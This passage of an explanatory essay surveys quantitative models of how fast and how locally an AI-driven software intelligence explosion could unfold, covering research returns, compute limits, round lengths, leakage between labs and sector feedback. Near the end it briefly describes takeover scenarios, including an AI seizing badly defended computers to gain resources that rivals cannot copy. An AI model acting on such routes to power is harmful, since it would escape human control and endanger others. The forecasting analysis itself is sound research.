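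The arguments about short periods and narrow ranges are good reasons to distrust the borrowed estimate of σ, but they don't show that the true value is higher. The other arguments do suggest a higher value, provided that AI research is more flexible than manufacturing and that at least one route to better AI needs few large experiments. Davidson relies on judgement for the size of the correction. After asking AI researchers what they would do with unlimited help, he finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up in research is below a factor of 10, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30. He infers that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

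A sceptic could accept Davidson's arithmetic but reject his intuition about the maximum speed. Davidson acknowledges this and thinks the position is worth developing.

Within Davidson's range, the value of σ matters little at first. With ten times the research labour, effort grows 2.8-fold if σ is 0.83 and 3.2-fold if σ is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, it grows 20-fold if σ is 0.83 and 316-fold if σ is 1. Davidson therefore expects a shortage of compute to matter mainly in the later stages. He gives a tentative 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, which he defines as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware.

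### Tasks that only people can do

A shortage of compute for experiments could hold research back, and so could work that AI can't yet do. Chan and colleagues found no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate or how tightly those tasks would constrain progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks how quickly the share of such tasks is shrinking.

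In his model, research consists of many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, which he calls capability. Efficiency is the amount of research work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. People can do every task but concentrate on those AI can't do. The number of people and the stock of chips stay fixed, and better software raises both capability and efficiency.

Tadepalli combines the tasks with a substitution formula. Its σ measures whether a lot of work on some tasks can make up for a lack of work on others, whereas Whitfill and Wu's σ measures whether researchers can replace experiments. Tadepalli assumes that his σ is below 1. Compute in his model only runs AI researchers. He leaves out compute for experiments, which he admits could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

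The human tasks set an upper limit on research effort, however many AI researchers there are:

maximum effort = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the human workforce. If σ is 0 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, the maximum is ten times what people could do alone, which is Häggström's result. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from *GATE*, the maximum is about 370 times what they could do alone. People put ten times as much work into each remaining task in both cases, but at the higher σ, abundant AI work on the other tasks also partly makes up for the shortage of work on the remaining ones.

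Greater efficiency alone can't sustain an explosion. If the share of tasks still done by people shrinks too slowly, those tasks limit the pace of research, however fast AI does the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol's observation that the activities that improve most slowly come to dominate costs.

Greater capability alone isn't enough either. Suppose a company's chips can do 50 times as much research work as its human staff. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the company has to spread that fixed amount of work over more tasks. Total effort can never exceed 51 times what the staff could do alone. Meanwhile, ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows.

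An explosion therefore needs both of these returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

In Tadepalli's model, when software gets 1% better, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ%. The lower of these two returns determines whether progress eventually accelerates. He defines an explosion as a growth rate that keeps rising while chips and human staff stay fixed. AI never quite reaches 100% of the tasks, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough.

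### Capability at 3.45 and efficiency at 1.07

Nobody can observe η or μ directly, but each return equals a ratio of growth rates that researchers can estimate. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in how efficiently AI does a fixed task by the yearly growth in research staff. His figures, as continuous rates, are 0.92 for efficiency (a factor of 2.5 a year) and 0.86 for staff (a factor of 2.4):

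efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

For capability, he starts with METR's 50% time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to larger training runs.

He then has to convert longer tasks into a larger share of research. From the time that skilled people took to complete METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the working hours that still need people. In the formula this corresponds to a factor of 1.31:

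capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

His own figure is 3.45. To allow for uncertainty in all six inputs, he drew 200,000 sets of values from ranges based on published evidence.

| | Main estimate | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
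| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He puts more trust in the finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws. In 37% of the draws, capability improves fast enough for an explosion but efficiency does not.

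The estimate that capability returns are well above the threshold depends on little data. Tadepalli fitted the factor of 1.31 to the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. When he included tasks of more than one hour, the factor fell to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 would have almost the same effect. With both changes, the returns would be about 0.5, well below the threshold. His ranges include values like these, which is why the median draw is so much lower than the main estimate.

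The efficiency figure is uncertain because published rates of improvement disagree. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a rate of 1.17 a year, estimated from the falling price of running openly available models. The other half is split equally between three estimates from training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision and 0.09 for the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. The price estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the scale-independent estimate alone would give 0.10. The result of 1.07, which is close to the threshold, therefore depends on how Tadepalli weighted conflicting studies.

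The figures also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, when hiring was very fast, while the training estimates mostly cover the decade before. If research staff grew more slowly in that decade, the ratio is too low. But counting experimental compute as research effort would raise the ratio's denominator from 0.86 to 1.15 and lower the efficiency returns to 0.80.

Tadepalli calculated how much knowing each input exactly would reduce the uncertainty about an explosion. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

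In Tadepalli's model, knowing σ would remove just 2% of the uncertainty, although σ decides the outcome for Whitfill and Wu. The low figure doesn't show that the compute objection is unimportant, because Tadepalli's σ affects only the capability returns, which are usually high enough anyway, and his model doesn't include experiments, which a shortage of chips could delay.

### Enough novices to equal one outstanding researcher

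Tadepalli built his model because he objected to how Jones's equation adds up everyone's research labour into a single quantity. If a first-year computer science student counts as a thousandth of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, then a thousand students are as good as Radford. Whatever the fraction, some number of students would do better AI research than he does. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and it is just as implausible that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

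Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in 2008 with his chimpanzee comparison, and it has now come back as a technical question about how to add up labour.

Dividing research into tasks answers part of the objection. If students can't do some of the tasks that Radford can, adding more students doesn't get those tasks done, and this limits what the whole group can achieve. In this model, a better mind is one that can do a wider range of tasks.

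Within each task, however, quality and quantity are still interchangeable. The model can treat an AI that chooses research directions brilliantly but uses many resources as equivalent to one that chooses them adequately and uses few. Tadepalli admits that his own criticism still applies here, though he finds the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. An AI with much better research taste than any person would count only as more efficient, so he leaves out explosions that such an AI might cause.

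His measure of capability, which ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, also captures little about quality of judgement. Choosing which idea to pursue might take an afternoon, whether a student or Radford does it, so it would count as a fairly easy task that AI should master early. METR's tasks are clearly scoped and automatically scored, unlike deciding what is worth studying.

Ho and Whitfill think that modelling intelligence properly could either raise or lower estimates of the feedback from better AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they ask whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers. If being smarter helps much more, the feedback is stronger than the usual estimates of *r* suggest. But if research output should also be measured by intelligence, *r* would be lower, because intelligence has probably grown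 much more slowly than effective compute.

Forethought's note cites a survey that tried to estimate the effect of quality. Eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. That is a large effect for a change that adds no staff, but it comes from eight guesses and covers only differences between people who already work at AI companies. Yudkowsky's claim was about minds well beyond the best of them.

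## How fast and how large an explosion the models allow

If *r* is above 1 and chips for experiments are not too scarce, AI progress accelerates once AI does the research, but it could stop after a tenfold improvement or continue through a trillionfold one. The size and speed of the explosion depend on how much research speeds up when AI takes it over, how far software can improve before reaching its limits, and how long each round of improvement takes. In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated the initial speed-up and the remaining room for improvement, then simulated what would follow.

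### The initial speed-up

Their simulation starts when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are equally capable and think 30 times as fast. The company then has 900 times as much research labour but the same chips. They also assume that nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice.

Having 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times as fast makes software improve about 15 times as fast, rather than 900, because the AI systems duplicate some of each other's work and have to share the chips. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute and give the two equal weight, so thinking 30 times as fast speeds up research by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or about 2.8, because λ, which accounts for duplicated work, is 0.6. The speedup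 from faster thinking is about twice the speedup from more researchers, which fits Yudkowsky's distinction between the two.

Davidson and Houlden also used a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that AI progress as a whole would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute about half of recent AI progress to software and the rest to growing compute, so software would have to improve ten times as fast to produce the whole fivefold speed-up on its own. When the same researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 28.

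The simulation draws the speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden kept the median low because weaker AI systems would probably have made many of the easy improvements already.

### How much better software could get

Software can't keep getting more efficient forever, because matching a top expert will always take some minimum amount of computation. To estimate the limit, Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 operations to train. Human learning takes about 10^24, as in Cotra's lifetime anchor. AI training would then have to become about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as efficient just to match human learning, and they allow for a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

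Human learning could also be much more efficient than it is. They guess how much each of several changes might add:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data than one person takes in | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Less time spent on irrelevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
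| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. The estimate uses 10 as the upper figure instead of 14, because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the distance to human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that rate.

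The largest entry in the table is shaky because it takes a rule for how much data a language model of a given size should train on and applies it to the brain. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 seconds of experience by the age of thirty, and it may follow a quite different rule. The table's total would also far exceed the largest recorded gain that Davidson and Houlden cite, a hundredfold improvement in three years for training a model equal to GPT-2. They consider the distance to the limits especially uncertain. Still, the table divides a broad guess, like Yudkowsky's thousandfold gain from removing wasted thought, into parts that people can dispute one at a time.

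The limits matter long before software reaches them. In the model, each doubling of software quality takes

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

where *p* measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. *r* here already includes the deduction for scarce experiments, so the threshold is still 1. Davidson and Houlden started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it several times, up to 4 and then down to 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They then assume that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches 0 at the limit.

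If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance. With eleven years of possible progress ahead, the acceleration ends after less than two years' worth. By then, at the median value of *p*, research is only about 30% faster than when automation began. If *r* starts at 2.4, the acceleration continues through 58% of the distance. These results assume that *r* declines steadily. Returns might instead collapse early because further gains need huge experiments, or hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limit.

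### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden measure AI progress by the number of years it would take at the recent rate. Three years separate GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and about three more separate ChatGPT from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in late 2024. With chips fixed, three years of overall AI progress requires six years of software progress.

The third column below gives the results of their Monte Carlo simulation. The last column is a rough calculation of what the results would be if research kept its initial speed and there were no limit on software.

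| AI progress | Time taken | Simulation | Constant speed after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns. For example, fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve at least six times as fast, and 60% of the range for the initial speed-up (2 to 32) is above six. Acceleration in some simulations roughly cancels the slowdown in others. The headline figure of about 60% therefore depends mainly on that range, which is based heavily on a few researchers' guesses. The returns to research matter much more for the four-month results, where acceleration doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for all of the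 chance of ten years' progress.

Even the milder outcomes would be dramatic. Davidson and Houlden cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of what six years of progress, or a millionfold increase in effective compute, might bring. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, could end with 30 million, each thinking at 120 times human speed and far more capable than any person.

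Davidson and Houlden also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. This raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year from 17% to 32%, although they had warned that their main simulation could exaggerate the explosion because earlier AI systems would use up the easy improvements. The gradual version starts from an earlier date, when software is further from its limits, and gives *r* a higher median of 1.7. They say that their general conclusion still holds. It does for three years of progress, where the chance hardly changes, but "unlikely" fits less well for ten years of progress at 32%.

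The simulation leaves out growth in the supply of chips, which would add to progress, and abrupt changes in how AI works. It also doesn't model how AI would make the improvements, for instance by writing better training data or inventing new architectures. Its developers put little faith in the exact figures. They think progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as today and might be more than 10 times as fast. They don't expect it to be 30 times as fast without a major change of paradigm, because that would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett are more sceptical and doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude.

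### Research taste after coding is automated

In December 2025, the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* published a model that follows AI from current systems to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path into three stages, each ending at a milestone:

1. **Automated Coder:** AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff.
2. **Superhuman AI Researcher:** AI that can do all AI research, with research taste equal to that of the best human researcher.
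3. **Artificial superintelligence:** AI that is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

After the first milestone, faster coding helps less and less, because finished programs have to wait for chips to run on. The project can still progress faster by choosing better experiments. An AI that learns twice as much from each experiment speeds up research as much as one that runs twice as many experiments.

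In simplified form, the model makes software grow at a rate proportional to

*T* × *X* / A^β

where *T* is research taste and *X* is the rate at which the project can run experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, *X* soon stops rising much. But better software also produces AI with better taste. If taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute, the growth rate is proportional to A^(*m* − β), so progress accelerates from better taste alone when *m* is greater than β. The AI Futures Project calls this a "taste-only singularity", although its model includes limits that prevent capability from reaching infinity.

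The condition resembles the usual threshold of λ > β, with *m* in place of λ, but the reason for the acceleration is different. Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into an equivalent number of extra workers, so a more intelligent AI counts as a larger workforce. The AI Futures Project considers taste a more natural measure because it expects taste to drive an explosion. It estimates *m* from the gap between top and median researchers and the speed at which AI has crossed the human range on other measures. The forecast therefore directly includes the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein, as the time AI takes to get from ordinary to outstanding judgement.

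With settings chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, 38% of simulations have a taste-only singularity, in which improvements in AI's research taste are enough on their own to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. In the median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only taste improved. The *AI 2027* model had assumed that each doubling would take about 70% as long as the one before. The newer model is less explosive mainly because AI's taste improves more slowly in it.

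The earlier model also mishandled diminishing returns before full automation. It assumed that if AI made research twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast forever, as if ideas never got harder to find. Correcting this and lowering the estimate of how much weaker AI helps moved the forecast for a superhuman coder about two years later.

The newer model's forecasts for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence vary widely. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years, though his personal forecast is faster. In some simulations, superintelligence follows within months of the Superhuman AI Researcher. In others, the explosion fizzles out, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the project gets more chips.

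METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model that doesn't distinguish taste from software engineering, so METR uses it to predict when automation will arrive but not how fast takeoff will be afterwards. METR also criticizes the AI Futures model for relying on a poorly measured trend. Changing one assumption about whether growth in AI's time horizon speeds up can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

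The forecasters have since revised the model, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives slightly earlier dates and reports more confidence in the evidence. The chance of a taste-only singularity is still very sensitive to new data on research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put their own measurement of it into the model in *TasteVal*, that chance rose from 51% to 88%, though they call the exercise a naive extrapolation.

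### Rounds of improvement take time

Both models use continuous equations, so each small improvement in software immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a company has to train and test a new system before putting it to work. Ord examined what happens if improvement comes in separate rounds that each take time. This makes it much harder to reach infinity at a finite date, which a power-law equation allows.

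Suppose that every three-month round increases capability by the square of its current level. Capability starts at 1, rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after fifteen months. This is far faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite at any given date, because the company has completed a finite number of rounds and each has added a finite amount. In the matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in rounds, capability reaches infinity after three months.

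Now suppose that the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's 2008 example, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a year. Even if each round adds only 1 to capability, capability passes every finite level before the year ends. This happens only if the rounds shorten fast enough. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time grows without limit, and capability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds.

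Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds of self-improvement could become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the tools around itself in seconds, but those gains probably run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change.

If each round of improvement multiplies capability by the same factor and rounds have a minimum length, growth speeds up as the rounds get shorter, then settles into a very fast exponential. It later levels off. The ceiling might be the best possible intelligence, but it could be much lower if neural networks or their training data limit capability first.

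An explosion can still be fast if each round has a minimum length. If a round takes two weeks and doubles capability, capability grows about 67-millionfold in a year. A minimum round length also makes the length of a training run important, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report it.

Eth and Davidson already identified training time as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion. Davidson and Houlden tested its effect in a version of their model where training time must halve whenever research speed doubles. The company does this by using some of its software gains to shorten training instead of to improve capability. If software would otherwise double five times before research became twice as fast, it now has to double six times. Adding this requirement changed their results by at most two percentage points. But their version lets training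 times shrink indefinitely, the assumption Ord doubts.

### Hours, months or years

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a takeoff to last weeks or hours. Davidson and Houlden report no probabilities for anything shorter than four months, but their equation allows faster explosions. With the initial speed-up, *r*, *p* and the distance to the limits all at the top of their ranges, the first doubling of software takes about 2.8 days and ten years of AI progress takes about eleven days. An explosion that lasts only hours is therefore impossible within their ranges. By the twentieth doubling, software would be doubling every quarter of an hour or less, so the company would have to train and test new systems in minutes.

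The fastest takeoffs that the AI Futures Project describes last months, starting from an AI that already matches the best human researcher. In Davidson's 2023 simulation, one takeoff in ten took less than about ten months. Ord gives no dates, and nobody knows how short a round of improvement can be, but his analysis makes it hard to see how the whole process could finish in a few hours.

These results count against a takeoff within hours or days only if AI keeps improving in roughly the way it does now. Yudkowsky expected a very fast takeoff partly because he thought an AI could take over other people's computers, whereas Davidson and Houlden hold the stock of chips fixed. He also expected deep new insights. Their model leaves out radical changes of paradigm, and they acknowledge that it will therefore underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. Someone who shares Byrnes's view that superintelligence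 needs a new kind of AI has little reason to accept their ranges.

The models easily allow takeoffs of several months to several years, and the evidence is too weak to narrow that range much. The range includes the two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky was willing to count as support for his argument.

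## One project or the whole economy

A takeoff that lasts a few months could happen inside one company or across hundreds of companies that keep pace with each other. This was the point Hanson pressed hardest in 2008. He thought AI as a whole might grow very quickly without one team outgrowing everyone else, because innovations leak, firms trade them, and every team depends on tools that other people make.

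In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Robin Hanson imagines UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve those same tools until it can enter and dominate most industries. To judge whether such a plan could work, he listed factors that determine how far the best competitor in any field pulls ahead. A lead grows when earlier wins make later ones easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and it shrinks when competitors can learn about each other's work, share technical standards or need inputs from each other.

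Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Unusually, the two men nearly agreed about what to measure on this question. Modellers have since studied recursivity in detail, as the feedback loop whose strength depends on *r*, but have paid much less attention to leaks.

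Most takeoff models can't represent Hanson's claim. Davidson's 2023 simulation tracks the world's supply of AI chips and the largest training run anyone can afford. Davidson and Houlden simulate one company, and the AI Futures Project models a leading project. These models produce the same explosion whether the nearest rival is a day or ten years behind.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their equations can represent either GDP or a single AI company's revenue. But a feedback loop can be stronger for one company than for the whole industry. A single company can spend its growing revenue on more chips without raising their price much. If every AI company tries to do the same, they bid against each other for a limited supply, so some of each company's gain comes at the expense of the others.

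### Lead, leakage and speed

A model of locality needs at least three quantities: the leader's head start in months, how quickly its discoveries reach rivals, and how much AI speeds up research. If AI makes progress ten times as fast as it is today and a rival stays four months behind, the leader is ahead by 40 months of progress at today's pace. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap in this way for any rival a few months behind.

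The length of each round of self-improvement also matters. If a round takes four months, a four-month lead puts the leader one round ahead. If a round takes two weeks, the same lead puts it at least eight rounds ahead, and if each round doubles capability, the leader is at least 256 times as capable as its rival. The gap would close if the leader reached a limit that the rival could also reach a few months later, so even an enormous lead might not last long.

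Leakage can be added with a simple equation. Let G be the gap between two companies, in months of progress at today's pace:

dG/dt = a − b − mG

Here a is the speed of the leader's research, b is the speed of the rival's own research, and m is the share of the gap that the rival closes each month by copying. If a is 1, b is 0.8 and m is 5%, the gap stays at four months, because copying exactly makes up for the rival's slower research. The table shows what happens if some of these speeds suddenly rise tenfold. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

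| What changes | Gap after one year | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' research and copying speed up | 4 months | 4 months |
| The leader's research and copying speed up | 18 months | 18 months |
| Both companies' research speeds up, but copying doesn't | 20 months | 40 months |
| Both companies' research speeds up, and copying stops | 28 months | No limit |
| Only the leader's research speeds up | 85 months | 184 months |

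Copying at today's rate makes little difference in a short takeoff. When both companies speed up their research, the gap after a year is 20 months with copying and 28 months without it. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if leaks speed up along with research, or if rivals automate their own research at about the same time.

Leaks might well speed up, because AI researchers could read a rival's papers and test its products far faster than people can, and anyone who steals a trained model gets all its abilities at once. But a leader could publish less and keep its best systems for internal use. The value of a leaked idea also depends on who receives it. The transformer gave larger gains in larger training runs, so a similar discovery would be worth less to a rival with fewer chips, however quickly it leaked.

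### How far behind the followers are

Some of the best data on leads concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In a finding dated May 29, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the most capable of these had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

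The figure is a rough measure of how long a published level of ability remains exclusive to companies that keep their models closed. It doesn't measure how far the leading company is ahead of its nearest closed rival, which might be only weeks behind. It also leaves out models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases. Those models would matter most if the leader were automating its own research.

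A four-month lag also doesn't show how the followers caught up. They might have copied published ideas, trained on the answers of closed models, or made the same discoveries independently. The difference matters for a forecast because a company that withholds its best model prevents rivals from training on that model's answers, but can't stop them from making their own discoveries.

Benchmarks may also make the lag look too short. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that benchmarks could overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers their scores.

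### Three laboratories in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical laboratories that compete with one another. In the model, takeoff runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Completing takeoff earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy what all three have at stake.

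In Gan's model, takeoff lasts 18 months if the laboratories race and 69 months if one rule binds them all and serves their joint interests. Only the 69 months is a result of the model. Gan took the 18 months as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

The model includes two extreme assumptions about leakage. During the race, no research leaks, so a laboratory's finish date depends only on its own work. In an idealized open-source case, every laboratory publishes all its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research makes their shared frontier more dangerous, so they all slow down to the 69-month pace without any rule. Gan acknowledges that real open releases come late and leave out some of the research.

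This complicates the 2008 debate, in which Yudkowsky defended "fast" and "local" as separate claims. If leaks remove the reward for getting ahead, they can make takeoff slower as well as less local. But this effect depends on laboratories taking the risk of catastrophe seriously, since a laboratory that saw no danger would have much less reason to slow down just because its rivals could see its work.

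The model's strongest assumption about locality is how sensitive the prize is to arrival dates. Gan's equations imply that a laboratory four months behind has covered only about 41% of the distance when the leader finishes. Yet finishing four months before two equal rivals raises a laboratory's expected share of the prize only from 33% to about 40%. Gan set the sensitivity so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The small advantage follows from that choice, so it isn't evidence against Yudkowsky, who would expect the leader to take almost everything.

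Gan also describes a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms decide how fast to advance while a disaster could harm both. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. This effect of secrecy on restraint is a separate question from how quickly one firm can copy another.

Modellers have thus mostly set this crux aside instead of measuring it. Estimating leakage would require knowing when one laboratory began using a technique, when its rivals did, and whether they copied it. Public papers and model releases give only part of that record, and the companies would have to supply the rest.

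### Sectors that improve one another

Another group of models comes closer to Hanson's picture of growth spread across an economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides research into sectors, such as software and hardware. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

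An example with two sectors, software and hardware, shows how this works. For a sector to grow at a steady percentage rate, the amount it improves each month must rise by 1% whenever its technology gets 1% better. Suppose 1% better software raises the monthly improvement in software by 0.7% and in hardware by 0.4%, while 1% better hardware raises the monthly improvement in hardware by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. Each sector's percentage growth rate would fall if it relied only on its own technology, because 0.7 is less than 1. But when both technologies get 1% better, the monthly improvement in each sector rises by 0.7% + 0.4%, or 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

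With more sectors, these numbers form a matrix:

M = [0.7 0.4; 0.4 0.7]

Each row of the matrix lists how strongly one sector's progress responds to the level of technology in every sector. The largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the whole network amplifies its own progress, is 1.1 here. Growth accelerates when it is greater than 1, a general condition that Cunningham and colleagues credit to Davidson and colleagues.

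The explosion requires links in both directions. If better hardware helps software research but the software never reaches hardware firms, one of the 0.4s becomes 0, the largest eigenvalue falls to 0.7, and growth slows in both sectors. In this example, a secretive software company that bought chips but shared nothing useful would not grow explosively unless it also took over hardware research.

The economic loop works through money. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that growth is explosive when each dollar spent running AI models ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. The AI might be doing AI research, but it could equally be making products or working on new medicines.

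In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. So even a software loop too weak to explode by itself could contribute to an explosion across the economy.

Tasks that resist automation don't change this conclusion as long as AI takes them over quickly enough. In Häggström's example, the 10% of the work that stays at its old pace limits the overall speedup to tenfold. If AI learned half of that work, the limit would double to twentyfold. Output can keep accelerating only if such limits rise ever faster, so the conclusion depends on the future pace of automation, which is also uncertain.

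In 2008 Hanson described similar cycles, in which one type of tool helps people improve a second, the second helps with a third, and so on back to the first. He thought that especially favourable "storms" of mutual improvement usually ended quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the world's growth rate. The eigenvalue condition is a precise way to ask whether a storm will continue. It also answers his objection that models with only two mutually reinforcing quantities are too simple, because it works for any number of sectors and includes diminishing returns.

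But the same matrix could describe a software research sector made up of a thousand competing firms or one monopolist. The links between sectors also assume that improvements reach the people who can use them, through trade or leakage, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this would happen. The model therefore shows that the kind of explosive growth Hanson considered possible is consistent, but not that it is more likely than a takeover by one project.

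### Fast research in a slow economy

AI research could also accelerate without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability is part of the core feedback loop. An AI that became steadily better at designing training methods but no better at running a hospital could still improve its algorithms faster and faster.

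Under their condition for accelerating algorithms, the direct effect of better algorithms on further progress and the indirect effect through narrow capability must add up to more than 1. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the sum must still be greater than 1 after adding a third term, which measures how the benefit of better algorithms for broad capability changes as algorithms improve.

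For example, suppose the first two effects add up to 1.2. If each 1% improvement in algorithms makes broad capability 0.3% less responsive to further improvements, the third term is −0.3 and the total is 0.9. Progress in algorithms then accelerates, but growth in broad capability does not.

This could happen if practical work depends on data that better algorithms can't replace. A computer can check in minutes or hours whether a new algorithm runs faster, but it may take years to learn whether a business strategy or medical treatment works. Cunningham and colleagues call their sharp division a strong simplification. They expect a narrow acceleration to include other work that is easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. They also say that progress there may eventually spread to harder tasks.

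Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers are consistent with both a lasting gap between narrow and broad capability and the ordinary delay while firms learn to use a new technology.

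A narrow acceleration could put one company years ahead in AI research without making it larger than the rest of the economy. By Hanson's measure, which was close to economic output, that company would not have taken over. But power can also come from breaking into computers, which could be among the narrow skills that improve quickly because success is easy to check. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that an AI that had seized badly defended computers could defend them against other AIs, giving it a resource its rivals couldn't copy or buy.

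## Measuring the feedback loop inside AI companies

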